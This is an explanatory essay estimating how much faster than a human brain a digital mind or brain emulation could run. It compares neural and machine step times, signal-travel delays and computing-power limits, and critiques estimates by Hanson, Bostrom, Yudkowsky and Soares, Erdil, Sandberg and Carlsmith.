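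The brain's time and the machine's time must be for the same step, whatever its length. Dividing Hanson's 20 milliseconds for the brain by the machine's time to compute one millisecond of brain activity gives a ratio 20 times too high.

Timing a complete task is a better way to compare whole thoughts. A person takes 150 to 300 milliseconds to recognise an animal in a photograph, or about 445 milliseconds if the task includes letting go of a button. Typing a 100-word paragraph takes at least 50 seconds, even for Zheng and Meister's fast typist, and longer if the typist has to think of what to write.

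## Timing the machine on the same step

After choosing a neural step, one has to find out how long a machine takes to do the same work. Clock rates are easy to look up, but no processor does a neuron's work in one tick, and the early estimates divided the two rates as if it did. Correcting them takes one more number, the count of machine cycles that must run one after another for each neural step:

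processing speed ratio = neural step time ÷ (machine cycle time × serial cycles per neural step)

Bostrom's figure of ten million results when the last number is 1. That number counts cycles that run one after another, so a thousand circuits working in parallel for ten cycles add ten to it, not ten thousand.

### From one transistor to a whole network

The "cycle" in the formula can be any electronic event, as long as the count is of that same event. The possible events differ by a factor of more than 400 million.

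The figure Hanson uses in *Scales* is at the fast end, a switching time of 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and Hanson cites work by William Deal's group at the defence company Northrop Grumman. Semiconductor Today (2010) reported that the group had built a circuit that worked at 0.67 terahertz, a record at the time. One oscillation at that frequency lasts 1.5 picoseconds. But the group was building amplifiers for radar, imaging and communications. An amplifier only has to make a weak wave stronger, while a logic gate has to switch fully between two levels and drive several other gates. Semiconductor Today's *Direct demonstration of 1THz performance in InP HEMTs* (2015) reports that the company later reached 1 terahertz with ten amplifying stages, which together made the signal about eight times stronger. Each stage therefore had a gain of only about 23%, which is far too little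 for a computer.

A processor's clock cycle is much longer, because a signal has to pass through a dozen or more gates and settle before the next tick. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* reports that the fastest production processor of 2012 ran at 5.5 gigahertz, and that enthusiasts had run another at 8.79 gigahertz by cooling it with liquid nitrogen. Even at that higher speed, a cycle takes 0.11 nanoseconds, about 75 times as long as Hanson's 1.5 picoseconds.

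Most AI programs run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have slower clocks than desktop processors but many more arithmetic circuits. GPUs also take a long time to fetch a number from memory. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this delay in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*. Their program followed a chain of addresses, each stored at the one before, so that no two reads could overlap. On Nvidia's H800, a read from the nearest memory took 33 cycles, or 19 nanoseconds at the chip's top clock rate. A read from main memory took 656 cycles, or about 370 nanoseconds. The older A100 needed 566 cycles, but its cycles are longer, so the same read took about 400 nanoseconds.

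Neural networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which computes the weighted sums for a whole layer of artificial neurons at once. GPUs have special circuits for it. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, found that a single instruction for these circuits takes 32 to 128 cycles on Nvidia's Hopper chips, or roughly 20 to 70 nanoseconds. They report about 11 cycles for the newer Blackwell chips, but that is probably only the time to issue the instruction. At the peak rate they measured, finishing the largest multiplication they timed would take about 80 nanoseconds, even if two of the chip's processing units shared it.

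A full matrix multiplication consists of many such instructions, and the GPU must first start the program and load the numbers. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at the AI research group Epoch, put the minimum time for a multiplication on an A100 at about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices.

The longest of these events is one pass through a whole network. In *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) tried to make this pass as short as possible for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 1.24 billion weights. Ordinary software splits each pass into about a hundred small programs, and starting each one takes 1.3 to 2.1 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, during which the chip does nothing useful. They merged these programs into one and cut a pass to less than 680 microseconds on a B200.

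They also found that in a pass of 600 microseconds, the chip spent 250 storing and reloading intermediate results and only 200 on arithmetic. The rest went on setup, synchronisation and waiting for weights. They had removed the overhead of running small operations as separate programs, but ordinary software still has it. In the tests in *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), this overhead took up 17 to 21% of the time for each step of text generation.

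| Electronic event | Time | Number that fit into 1 millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| One oscillation of the 2010 amplifier | 1.5 picoseconds | 670 million |
| One clock cycle (H800) | 0.57 nanoseconds | 1.8 million |
| Read from the nearest memory (H800) | 19 nanoseconds | 53,000 |
| Read from main memory (H800) | 370 nanoseconds | 2,700 |
| Starting a small program (H100) | 1.3 microseconds | 770 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication (A100) | 4.5 microseconds | 220 |
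| One pass through a small language model (B200) | 680 microseconds | 1.5 |

The last column also gives speed ratios. Each number is the processing speed ratio of a machine that could do a millisecond of the brain's work in a single event of the kind listed in that row. The ratio is nearly two million if a neural step corresponds to one clock cycle, and close to 1 if it corresponds to one pass through a small network.

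### Two estimates with a serial count

Hanson's estimate is for an emulation. It assumes that a neuron takes 20 milliseconds to react and that a program could work out the neuron's response in 10,000 of the fastest circuit cycles:

20 milliseconds ÷ (1.5 picoseconds × 10,000) = 20 milliseconds ÷ 15 nanoseconds ≈ 1.3 million

Hanson rounds this to a million. He presents the count of 10,000 cycles as a guess, which it is, and says the speedup would follow if an algorithm that ran in that many cycles existed. He supports the guess by arguing that quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles. The speedup, he adds, also requires energy and cooling to be cheap enough for the fastest circuits.

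Hanson's count of 10,000 cycles may well be reasonable, but the cycle time isn't, because no computer runs at the speed of that amplifier. A desktop processor's cycle takes 0.3 to 0.5 nanoseconds, so 10,000 cycles take 3 to 5 microseconds and the ratio falls to between 4,000 and 6,700. Changing the neural step from 20 milliseconds to the 15 that fits the visual system matters much less, lowering the ratio by only a quarter.

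Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar calculation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that argues against building superhuman AI. They assume that transistors switch a billion times per second, that unusually fast neurons spike a hundred times per second, and that the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations:

10 milliseconds ÷ (1 nanosecond × 1,000) = 10,000

They conclude that a machine could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster, even on modern hardware. They use 10 milliseconds as the neural step, but that is the time between a busy neuron's spikes, not the time a neuron takes to respond. With a step of 1 millisecond and the same 1,000 operations, the ratio is 1,000.

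In an online supplement to the book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares narrow the claim. They say the 1,000 illustrates how fast the abstract work of thinking could go in principle, and does not predict what it takes to simulate a neuron down to its neurotransmitters. They start from a crude brain in which every neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits work out which neurons fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but it would leave out differences between spikes and could not learn. To allow for more detail, they suppose that a spike's strength has to change 1,000 times in a row on its way along the fibre, with each change depending on the last, an assumption they consider very generous.

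The 1,000 operations cover only the information that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. That computation combines the neuron's inputs, so it is probably most of the work. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series. If it needed exactly a thousand, the total would be 2,000 and the ratio 5,000, so the omission matters little if they are right. But they give no calculation, only the general observation that biology does most things in parallel.

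### What existing chips do with their cycles

Erdil had already objected to this kind of argument in January 2024, arguing that a GPU does nothing useful in a single clock cycle. A matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds, which is more than 6,000 cycles at the chip's clock rate of 1.41 gigahertz. A multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 cycles.

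Language models of the time had on the order of 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that had to happen in sequence. Erdil multiplied these together:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

A language model makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) and must finish each one before starting the next. A pass of 20 milliseconds therefore gives 50 tokens per second, which Erdil compared to human reading speed. A company can serve many users in those 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't make any single text come out faster.

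These figures are dated, since the A100 came out in 2020, and 50 tokens per second was never a physical limit. That rate assumes 100 microseconds per multiplication, which is the time for one large enough to keep the chip busy. Smaller multiplications are faster but leave most of the chip idle. At the 4.5-microsecond minimum, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, giving about 1,100 tokens per second. Spector and colleagues came close to this speed in practice. Their model has 16 layers with four sequential multiplications each and takes 680 microseconds per pass, or about 10 microseconds per multiplication, including all the time spent on memory. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) replaces the original estimate with a model that counts four sequential multiplications per ordinary layer, twice as many as before, and adds about a microsecond for each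 message between neighbouring chips.

The objection still applies to anyone who puts a 1 in the formula for a machine that uses GPUs, because thousands of cycles pass between useful results, most of them spent moving numbers and waiting. Erdil went further, arguing that the models of the time did not think faster than humans at all if the quality of the thinking counts as well as its speed. In the comments under the post, Erdil accepted that AIs can think faster than humans, but not ten million times faster.

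Erdil prefers to compare the total arithmetic that brains and machines do per second. This measures throughput, so it can't show how long one machine takes to finish a thought.

### Total work and serial depth

The argument started again in late 2025, when critics on social media called Yudkowsky and Soares's passage an egregious error. Readers on LessWrong, the forum where Erdil's post had appeared, tried to work out exactly what was wrong with the passage.

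The phrase "transistor operations" was part of the trouble. One critic took it to mean the total number of times transistors switch, and thought the true number for a spike might be in the billions. On that reading, 1,000 is far too low. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each, so a single multiplication involves about 20,000 transistors. Giving each of a neuron's 1,000 inputs its own multiplier would take about 20 million.

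Another reader answered that 1,000 must be the number of sequential operations, each involving any number of transistors, and the critic accepted that the passage could mean this. It is surely what Yudkowsky and Soares meant, because their division gives 10,000 only if each operation takes a nanosecond and starts after the previous one finishes. They also state in their supplement that the changes happen in series. "Clock cycles" would have been a clearer term. A multiplication takes around eight cycles, so 1,000 cycles allow about 125 multiplications or additions in sequence.

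For a simple neuron, 1,000 cycles is generous by a factor of about ten. Suppose the neuron multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. All the multiplications can happen at once, and adding in pairs takes ten rounds, so the neuron needs eleven operations in sequence. At eight cycles each, they take about 88 cycles, which leaves more than 900 for everything else.

A different critic offered a counterexample, but a reader pointed out that it counted 7,000 times too much arithmetic. The critic imagined 7,000 neurons that all connect to each other, described by a 7,000 by 7,000 table of weights, and treated each round of spikes as a multiplication of two such tables. That multiplication takes an H100 about a millisecond, or more than a million cycles. The round takes perhaps 10 milliseconds in the brain, so by this estimate the machine would be only ten times faster.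 But the neurons have only one list of 7,000 activities at any moment, so each round multiplies the table by that list, not by a second table.

In the corrected example, the table has 49 million weights. At 16 bits each, they fill 98 megabytes, which an H100 needs about 29 microseconds to read from its main memory. This gives a ratio of about 340. A chip with a separate multiplier for every weight would not have to read anything from memory. It would do all 49 million multiplications at once, then add the results in 13 rounds. At eight cycles each, these 14 operations would take 64 nanoseconds at the H100's clock rate.

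| How the machine updates 7,000 neurons | Time | Ratio to 10 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's version, with 7,000 times too much arithmetic | about 1 millisecond | 10 |
| H100, reading every weight from main memory | 29 microseconds | 340 |
| A multiplier for every weight | 64 nanoseconds | 160,000 |

The machines in the second and third rows do the same arithmetic on the same network. The ratio is more than 400 times higher in the third row because that machine has about 87 times as many multipliers as an H100 and spends no time loading weights. Doubling the number of connections would double the time in the second row, whereas the machine in the third row would need twice as many multipliers but at most one more round of additions.

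More work per neuron lowers the possible speed only if the extra work has to happen in sequence or the machine lacks the parts to do it in parallel, so the critics were wrong to think it must. But they were right about the machines that people actually use, which keep their weights in memory and share a limited number of multipliers among them. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about "modern hardware" is true of modern transistors, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean modern AI chips, for which the calculation doesn't work.

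One of the critics, who had called it utterly false that AI would think drastically faster, withdrew the objection during the discussion because of an argument about power. The brain spreads about 20 watts through a large volume, while a chip can use thousands of times more power in the same space, so there is plenty of room to run the brain's computations faster. This is a reason to expect some speedup, but it doesn't establish how many sequential operations a neuron's work takes, so the withdrawal doesn't settle whether 1,000 is the right number.

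### Circuits made for one network

A few machines do give a network its own circuits. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, a first set of chips has a few microseconds to select which collisions to keep. In *Sub-microsecond Transformers for Jet Tagging on FPGAs*, Laatu, Sun and colleagues (2025) fitted a complete transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, onto one programmable chip for this purpose. The transformer identifies what kind of particle produced a spray of debris. The researchers stored each weight with as few bits as it needed and used additions in place of multiplication by fixed weights. Most versions answered in 78 to 140 nanoseconds, about a tenth of the time an H100 takes just to start a program.

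That network is tiny and processes at most 64 particles at a time, but the approach also works at a much larger scale. The startup Taalas permanently wired Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, into a chip called the HC1. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip produces almost 17,000 tokens per second for each user, or one every 59 microseconds. The model has 32 layers, so at four multiplications per layer, each multiplication takes about half a microsecond, a tenth of the A100's minimum.

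The HC1 gets this speed by giving up flexibility. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the company compressed the weights to three and six bits, and that the model was more than a year and a half old when the chip came out. A digital mind in fixed circuits would have a worse problem, because it couldn't form lasting memories by changing its connections. It would need rewritable weights stored next to the circuits that use them.

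The comment under Erdil's post that gave every weight its own circuit came from an engineer who works on AI chips. Its ratio of 1.8 million allowed one clock cycle for each step of a millisecond. In a later comment the engineer allowed ten, one for the multiplication and nine for the rest. To reach a million times the brain's speed, the chip would then need a 10-gigahertz clock:

1 millisecond ÷ (0.1 nanoseconds × 10) = 1 million

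No production processor runs that fast, and ten cycles are too few for a neuron with 1,000 inputs if each operation takes eight cycles. With 88 cycles at the H100's 1.755 gigahertz, the ratio is about 20,000. This is within a factor of two of what Yudkowsky and Soares suggested, but it applies to a chip nobody has built and a neuron that only adds its inputs.

### How detail changes the count

How many cycles it takes to emulate a real neuron depends on how much of the neuron the emulation has to reproduce, and neuroscientists don't agree on that. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* notes that no official list of the necessary components exists, but argues that any list must include the wiring between neurons, some of the brain's other cells, and the systems that adjust how neurons behave, such as hormones.

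Much of this would add work without adding delay. If each patch of a neuron's membrane contains ten kinds of channel instead of two, the machine can compute all ten at the same time. Hormones act over seconds or longer, so the program can update them occasionally while everything else continues. The delay grows when the program must take shorter time steps, because it can't start one step until it has finished the previous one.

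The table below compares three levels of detail on a machine with a 1-gigahertz clock and as many parallel circuits as it needs. The cycles per update are assumptions for illustration.

| What the emulation tracks | Brain time per update | Serial cycles per update | Serial cycles per 10 milliseconds | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and weighted inputs | 1 millisecond | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
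| Voltage along each branch of the cell | 0.025 milliseconds | 200 | 80,000 | 125 |
| Single molecules at the synapses | 1 microsecond | 200 | 2 million | 5 |

The first row reproduces Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate. They allow 1,000 operations between spikes, or 100 cycles per millisecond, which is enough for a neuron that multiplies and adds. The second row needs far more. At NEURON's default step of 0.025 milliseconds, a program makes 400 updates in the 10 milliseconds between spikes, so 1,000 operations would leave two and a half cycles for each update, less than a single multiplication takes.

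Detail can also lengthen each update. The voltage at any point on a dendrite depends on the voltage at the points next to it, so NEURON works from the tips of the branches to the cell body and then back out, which takes longer the more points there are along the way. Other methods can do more of this in parallel, but they require extra arithmetic.

Programmers can sometimes avoid short steps. If a cell's voltage changes slowly most of the time, the program can take long steps and shorten them only during a spike. Programmers can also replace the detailed model with a simpler one that produces the same spikes from the same inputs, which would move an emulation from the second row of the table towards the first. Nobody knows whether a simpler model would work for every type of neuron in a human brain. If an emulation had to follow single molecules in steps of a microsecond, adding chips would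 not get it past a ratio of about 5. It would need a faster clock or fewer cycles per update.

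## Comparing signal delays

The second classic way to estimate a speed ratio compares the time signals take to travel between parts of a machine with the time spikes take to travel along nerve fibres. The machine would have this delay even if it computed every neuron's response instantly. Drexler based his 1986 estimate of one million on a rough version of this comparison. Hanson's version, in *Scales*, gives a ratio between one million and 300 million.

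### How fast nerve fibres conduct

A spike moves along a fibre by driving current ahead of it, which opens channels in the next stretch of membrane and renews the spike there. A wide fibre offers this current less resistance, so the current reaches farther ahead and the spike travels faster. Many fibres are also wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation with small gaps. Little current leaks through the myelin, so the fibre only has to renew the spike at the gaps. A myelinated fibre conducts at roughly 6 metres per second for each micrometre (thousandth of a millimetre) of width.

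Hanson gives 0.5 to 120 metres per second for fibres in the human brain, but both extremes better match nerves elsewhere in the body. The Conversation's *It feels instantaneous, but how long does it really take to think* gives 70 to 120 metres per second for the thick myelinated fibres between the spinal cord and the muscles, and 0.5 to 2 for the thin unmyelinated fibres that carry pain.

Most fibres in the brain are thin. Thick fibres take up too much room to be common, since doubling a fibre's width quadruples its cross-section. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) used an electron microscope to measure myelinated fibres from the white matter of three human brains, the bundles under the cortex that connect distant areas. The widest fibre was 9 micrometres across, but the average in most samples was below 1. Inside the cortex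 itself, most fibres have no myelin, and Budd and Kisvárday (2012), in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, put their speed at 0.1 to 0.6 metres per second.

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, which lets researchers time signals directly. Lemaréchal, Jedynak and colleagues (2021), in *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays*, used recordings from 780 such patients. Doctors had sent a brief current into one part of the brain and recorded the response in others. The researchers fitted a model that separated the signal's travel time along the nerve fibre from the response of the cells at the far end. In patients over 15, the median travel time was 10.2 milliseconds and the median speed was 3.9 metres per second.

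*Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) reports speeds based on the timing of the peak response in 74 patients. Adult speeds were about 3 to 6 metres per second in long fibres and 2 to 3 in short ones. These times include the response of the receiving cells, so the fibres must be somewhat faster. Children's long fibres were about half as fast as adults', so a machine's signals would have roughly twice the advantage over a child's brain that they have over an adult's.

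A few connections are faster than these typical speeds. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found rare high-speed connections among many slow ones in 17 people. Liewald and colleagues calculate that a spike would need to travel at 30 metres per second to cover the brain's longest connections, about 15 centimetres, in 5 milliseconds. The widest fibre they measured could probably carry a spike at that speed.

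### How fast electronic signals travel

Hanson assumes that signals on a circuit board travel at half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. Sandberg's 2018 paper on the economics and ethics of faster computing, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives signal speeds of 50 to 99% of light speed for electric cables and about 70% for optical fibre. Raising the signal speed to the speed of light would only double Hanson's ratio. Switching speed has much more room to improve, since Sandberg estimates that computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than the physical limit for ordinary matter.

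The fine wires on a chip are much slower. The far end of a wire reaches a new voltage only once the wire has charged, and a very thin wire charges slowly because its resistance is high. Doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and its capacitance (the charge it holds at a given voltage), so the delay quadruples. If a signal takes 50 picoseconds to cross a 1-millimetre wire, it takes 5 nanoseconds to cross a 1-centimetre wire of the same kind.

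Chip designers get round this by breaking long wires into short pieces, with a small amplifier called a repeater between them. With a repeater every millimetre, the signal in this example crosses the centimetre in a little over half a nanosecond. Light would take a fifteenth of that time. Sandberg assumes in the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* that signals on a chip travel at a tenth of light speed. This is a reasonable round figure, though slightly high for the thinnest wires.

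### From speeds to delays

Hanson calculates the ratio by dividing one signal speed by another. Half the speed of light is 1.25 million times (rounded by Hanson to a million) as fast as 120 metres per second, and 300 million times as fast as 0.5 metres per second. Using 0.1 to 30 metres per second, which fits the cortex and its connections, gives a range of 5 million to 1.5 billion.

But a slow fibre does not necessarily cause a long delay, because the slowest fibres are usually short. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* (2025) found that when light stimulated a mouse's hand, the brain area for movement responded 10 milliseconds after the area for touch. The effective speed, including the time at synapses, was only 0.14 metres per second, so the signal travelled about 1.4 millimetres. In Lemaréchal and colleagues' patients, a signal could travel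 about 4 centimetres in the same time.

It is therefore better to compare delays, which also allows the machine to differ in size from the brain:

ratio of delays = (brain distance ÷ nerve speed) ÷ (machine distance ÷ signal speed)

A spike takes 10 milliseconds to travel along a fibre 10 centimetres long that conducts at 10 metres per second, which is close to the median delay in Lemaréchal and colleagues' patients. At half the speed of light, a signal crosses a machine 10 centimetres long in 0.67 nanoseconds, so the ratio of the two delays is 15 million. If the machine fills a data hall 100 metres long, the ratio falls to 15,000.

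| Machine | Distance | Signal speed, as a share of light speed | Delay | Ratio to 10 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chip | 1 cm | 10% | 0.33 nanoseconds | 30 million |
| Circuit board the size of a brain | 10 cm | 50% | 0.67 nanoseconds | 15 million |
| Single chip the size of a brain | 10 cm | 10% | 3.3 nanoseconds | 3 million |
| Cabinet | 1.5 m | 50% | 10 nanoseconds | 1 million |
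| Data hall | 100 m | 50% | 0.67 microseconds | 15,000 |
| Two sites joined by optical fibre | 1,000 km | 70% | 4.8 milliseconds | 2 |

The formula can also be used to find how large a machine can be for a desired speed ratio. At half the speed of light, a signal covers 1,500 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. Dividing that distance by the ratio gives the greatest distance allowed between parts that have to exchange signals, which is 1.5 kilometres for a ratio of 1,000 and 1.5 metres for a ratio of a million.

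Some parts would have to be even closer together. If one neuron affects its neighbour within a millisecond, the machine has a tenth as long to deliver the signal as in the previous case. At a speed ratio of a million, the parts corresponding to those two neurons can therefore be at most 15 centimetres apart.

### Messages and switches

These figures assume a plain wire from sender to receiver. In a data hall, a chip has to package its results as a message and pass it to a network, where switches read the address and forward it. Each of these operations takes time, however short the cable is:

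machine delay = distance ÷ signal speed + time to send and receive + number of switches × time per switch

In Erdil's 2025 model of language models, a message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond. With that delay, the ratio can't exceed 10,000, even if the chips touch. Suppose a message across the 100-metre hall also passes through three switches that each add 0.3 microseconds. The total delay is then 0.67 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.57 microseconds, and the ratio drops from 15,000 to about 3,900. Moving everything into one cabinet would raise the ratio only to about 5,200, because 1.9 of the 2.57 microseconds don't depend on distance.

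A speed ratio of a million leaves 10 nanoseconds for a signal to travel the whole way. The H800 chip takes 19 nanoseconds just to read its nearest memory, so a machine this fast would need direct wiring between its parts and a different way of storing data.

### Why faster machines must be smaller

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expresses the same constraint as the number of processing cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system:

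S = length ÷ (signal speed × cycle time)

For the brain, Sandberg uses a length of 10 centimetres, a speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle of 1 millisecond, which makes S equal to 1. At the 3.9 metres per second that Lemaréchal and colleagues measured, S is about 26. For a microprocessor of the time, S was between 0.001 and 0.01, so signal delays hardly slowed the chip. If engineers made a system's cycles a million times shorter without changing its size, S would be a million times larger and the parts would be idle nearly all the time, waiting for signals. Engineers would have to shrink the system to prevent this.

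The blog post derives the limit for a sphere from the time light takes to cross it, which is 2R/c for a sphere of radius R, where c is the speed of light. If light must cross within one cycle of length t, R must be less than ct/2, or less than ct/4 if an answer must come back in the same cycle. For a cycle of one nanosecond, the radius can be at most 15 centimetres. For a cycle of one femtosecond, which is a million times shorter, the maximum is 0.15 micrometres, thinner than almost any nerve fibre. A computer the size of the Earth could run at only about 25 cycles per second.

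In the 1999 paper, Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres, twenty times the 1,500 kilometres allowed by the rule above. The limits differ because they are based on the timing of different events. Sandberg considers the mind as a whole, which acts over hundreds of milliseconds, and light covers 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds. But signals can go back and forth between brain areas several times in that period, and a machine with time for only one crossing could not reproduce them all. The shorter distance is therefore the safer guide for an emulation.

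A larger system can still work if its parts synchronize locally and exchange results more slowly. Sandberg points out that the brain works somewhat like this, with fast low-level systems handling much of perception and movement and slower high-level systems intervening when needed. In a very large machine, the parts might run thousands of times faster than a brain while the whole ran no faster than a person. Anyone quoting a speed ratio for such a machine would have to say which level they had timed.

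### When signal delay sets the limit

Hanson presents the ratio as the maximum speedup for a machine the size of a brain, if signal delay limits its speed. Faster transmission would not shorten the processing at either end. Budd and Kisvárday put the minimum delay between two cortical areas at about 10 milliseconds, and say that a resting neuron needs at least 5 to 10 milliseconds to collect its input and fire. If travel accounts for half of the 10-millisecond delay, replacing the fibre with an infinitely fast wire would only double the speed.

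In an emulation, signals can travel while the machine computes. If a spike takes 10 milliseconds to reach its target in the brain, an emulation with 1-millisecond steps has ten steps in which to send the signal across the machine. The emulation's speed is then limited by the lower of the two speed ratios, one for computing and one for signals.

In the previous section, Hanson's 10,000 cycles per neural response gave a computing ratio of 4,000 to 6,700 at a desktop processor's clock rate, and a chip with a separate multiplier for each connection gave about 20,000. If either machine fits in the space of a brain, the signal ratio of 15 million does not limit its speed. In a 100-metre hall with plain wires, the limit of 15,000 would slow the second machine but not the first. With the message and switch delays in the example, the limit of 3,900 would slow both.

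An AI of another design has no nerve delays to reproduce, so the bound is looser. It may need fewer signals in sequence than a brain does for the same thought, so its speed ratio could exceed the ratio of delays. It may also need more, and if it can't do anything useful while it waits for them, each delay adds to its computing time.

Signal delay is most likely to matter for machines that get their speed from a huge number of parallel circuits, because the circuits take up space. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Giving each synapse its own multiplier would take about 140,000 square metres of silicon, a square 380 metres on a side, at the H100's density of about 564,000 multipliers on 8 square centimetres. Signals travelling at half the speed of light would limit that machine to a speed ratio of about 4,000, a fifth of what its circuits could reach without the delay. Stacking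 the silicon in layers would bring the parts closer together, but it would also concentrate their heat.

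## Limiting the estimate by computing power and energy

A third way to estimate a speed ratio is to ask how much arithmetic a machine can do. The usual measure is **FLOP/s**, floating-point operations per second, where an operation is typically one addition or multiplication. A machine with more FLOP/s than a mind needs at human speed can at best run it proportionally faster:

highest speed ratio = FLOP/s available ÷ FLOP/s needed at human speed

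An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If a mind needs that much to run at human speed, one H100 has enough throughput to run it at that speed, and 1,000 have enough for 1,000 times human speed. But this estimate considers only throughput, and extra chips speed up a single mind only if its computation can be divided among them.

### How far extra processors help

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of work that processors can't share. If one processor spends a fraction s of its time on such work, n processors do the whole job faster by a factor of

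1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Adding processors can speed up a mind by a factor of at most 1 ÷ s, where s is the share of a single processor's running time spent on work that must happen in sequence. If one processor can run a mind at human speed and spends a ten-thousandth of its time on such work, adding more processors of the same kind can't make the mind run more than 10,000 times faster than a human.

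| Processors | Speed ratio | Hardware per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 99 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 101 |

Going from 10,000 processors to a million roughly doubles the speed and makes each subjective hour 50 times as expensive.

Nobody knows the serial fraction s for a human emulation. It is probably small, because a machine can update all the neurons in a time step independently, and only the chain of operations within the step has to run in sequence. With 86 billion neurons split among 100,000 processors, each processor would still have 860,000 neurons to update.

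Communication between processors gets harder, though, when more of them are added to speed up the emulation. Suppose each processor simulates one cube of the brain, with signals entering and leaving through the cube's faces. If each cube is divided into eight smaller ones, every processor has an eighth of the neurons but a quarter of the surface. The emulation can run eight times faster, but each processor then has to send and receive twice as much data per second. With a million times as many processors running the emulation a million times faster, each one handles 100 times as much traffic. Unless the links between processors improve to match, the processors will spend time idle, waiting for data.

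### How much arithmetic a brain needs

Many authors take their divisor from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating this power.

The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signalling. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and each spike takes 1 to 100 operations to model, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The functional method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures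 per second, which is an upper bound on its FLOP/s if each FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit. The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information the brain moves. Carlsmith discusses this last method only briefly and did not vet its estimates.

Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Carlsmith puts the probability of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. These are the judgements of one person, a philosopher by training, who warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts who agreed to talk may have favoured low figures.

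Later authors have mostly stayed close to this estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises Carlsmith's figure to about 3 × 10¹⁶ because the brain is unusually efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and explains that published figures range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ because researchers count different neural events as operations.

Carlsmith asks about task performance, such as solving a programming problem within an hour. A machine could match a person at such tasks without working like a brain, and perhaps without experiencing anything. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal activity, which may take far more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues call the amount needed "radically uncertain" and cite a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom.

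Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple human emulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, mostly for synapses. Simulations typically update everything every 0.1 milliseconds, so 10¹⁴ synapses need 10¹⁸ updates per second, at ten operations each. Carlsmith's mechanistic method gives a much lower total, mainly because it counts work only when a spike arrives. Programs can use the same shortcut, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to reduce the requirement by several orders of magnitude, though it works less well for detailed neuron models whose voltages change continuously. However, their emulations can't form new lasting memories, and adding that ability would take more arithmetic.

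The choice of requirement changes the ratio enormously. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that the AI company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

| FLOP/s needed at human speed | Where the figure comes from | Highest speed ratio on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 100,000 |
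| 10¹⁷ | top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | fairly simple emulation | 10 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, under 10% that more is needed | 0.1 |
| 10³⁰ | top of the 2008 range | one ten-billionth |

In the last row, a single subjective second would take more than 300 years.

### The hardware for a million-fold speedup

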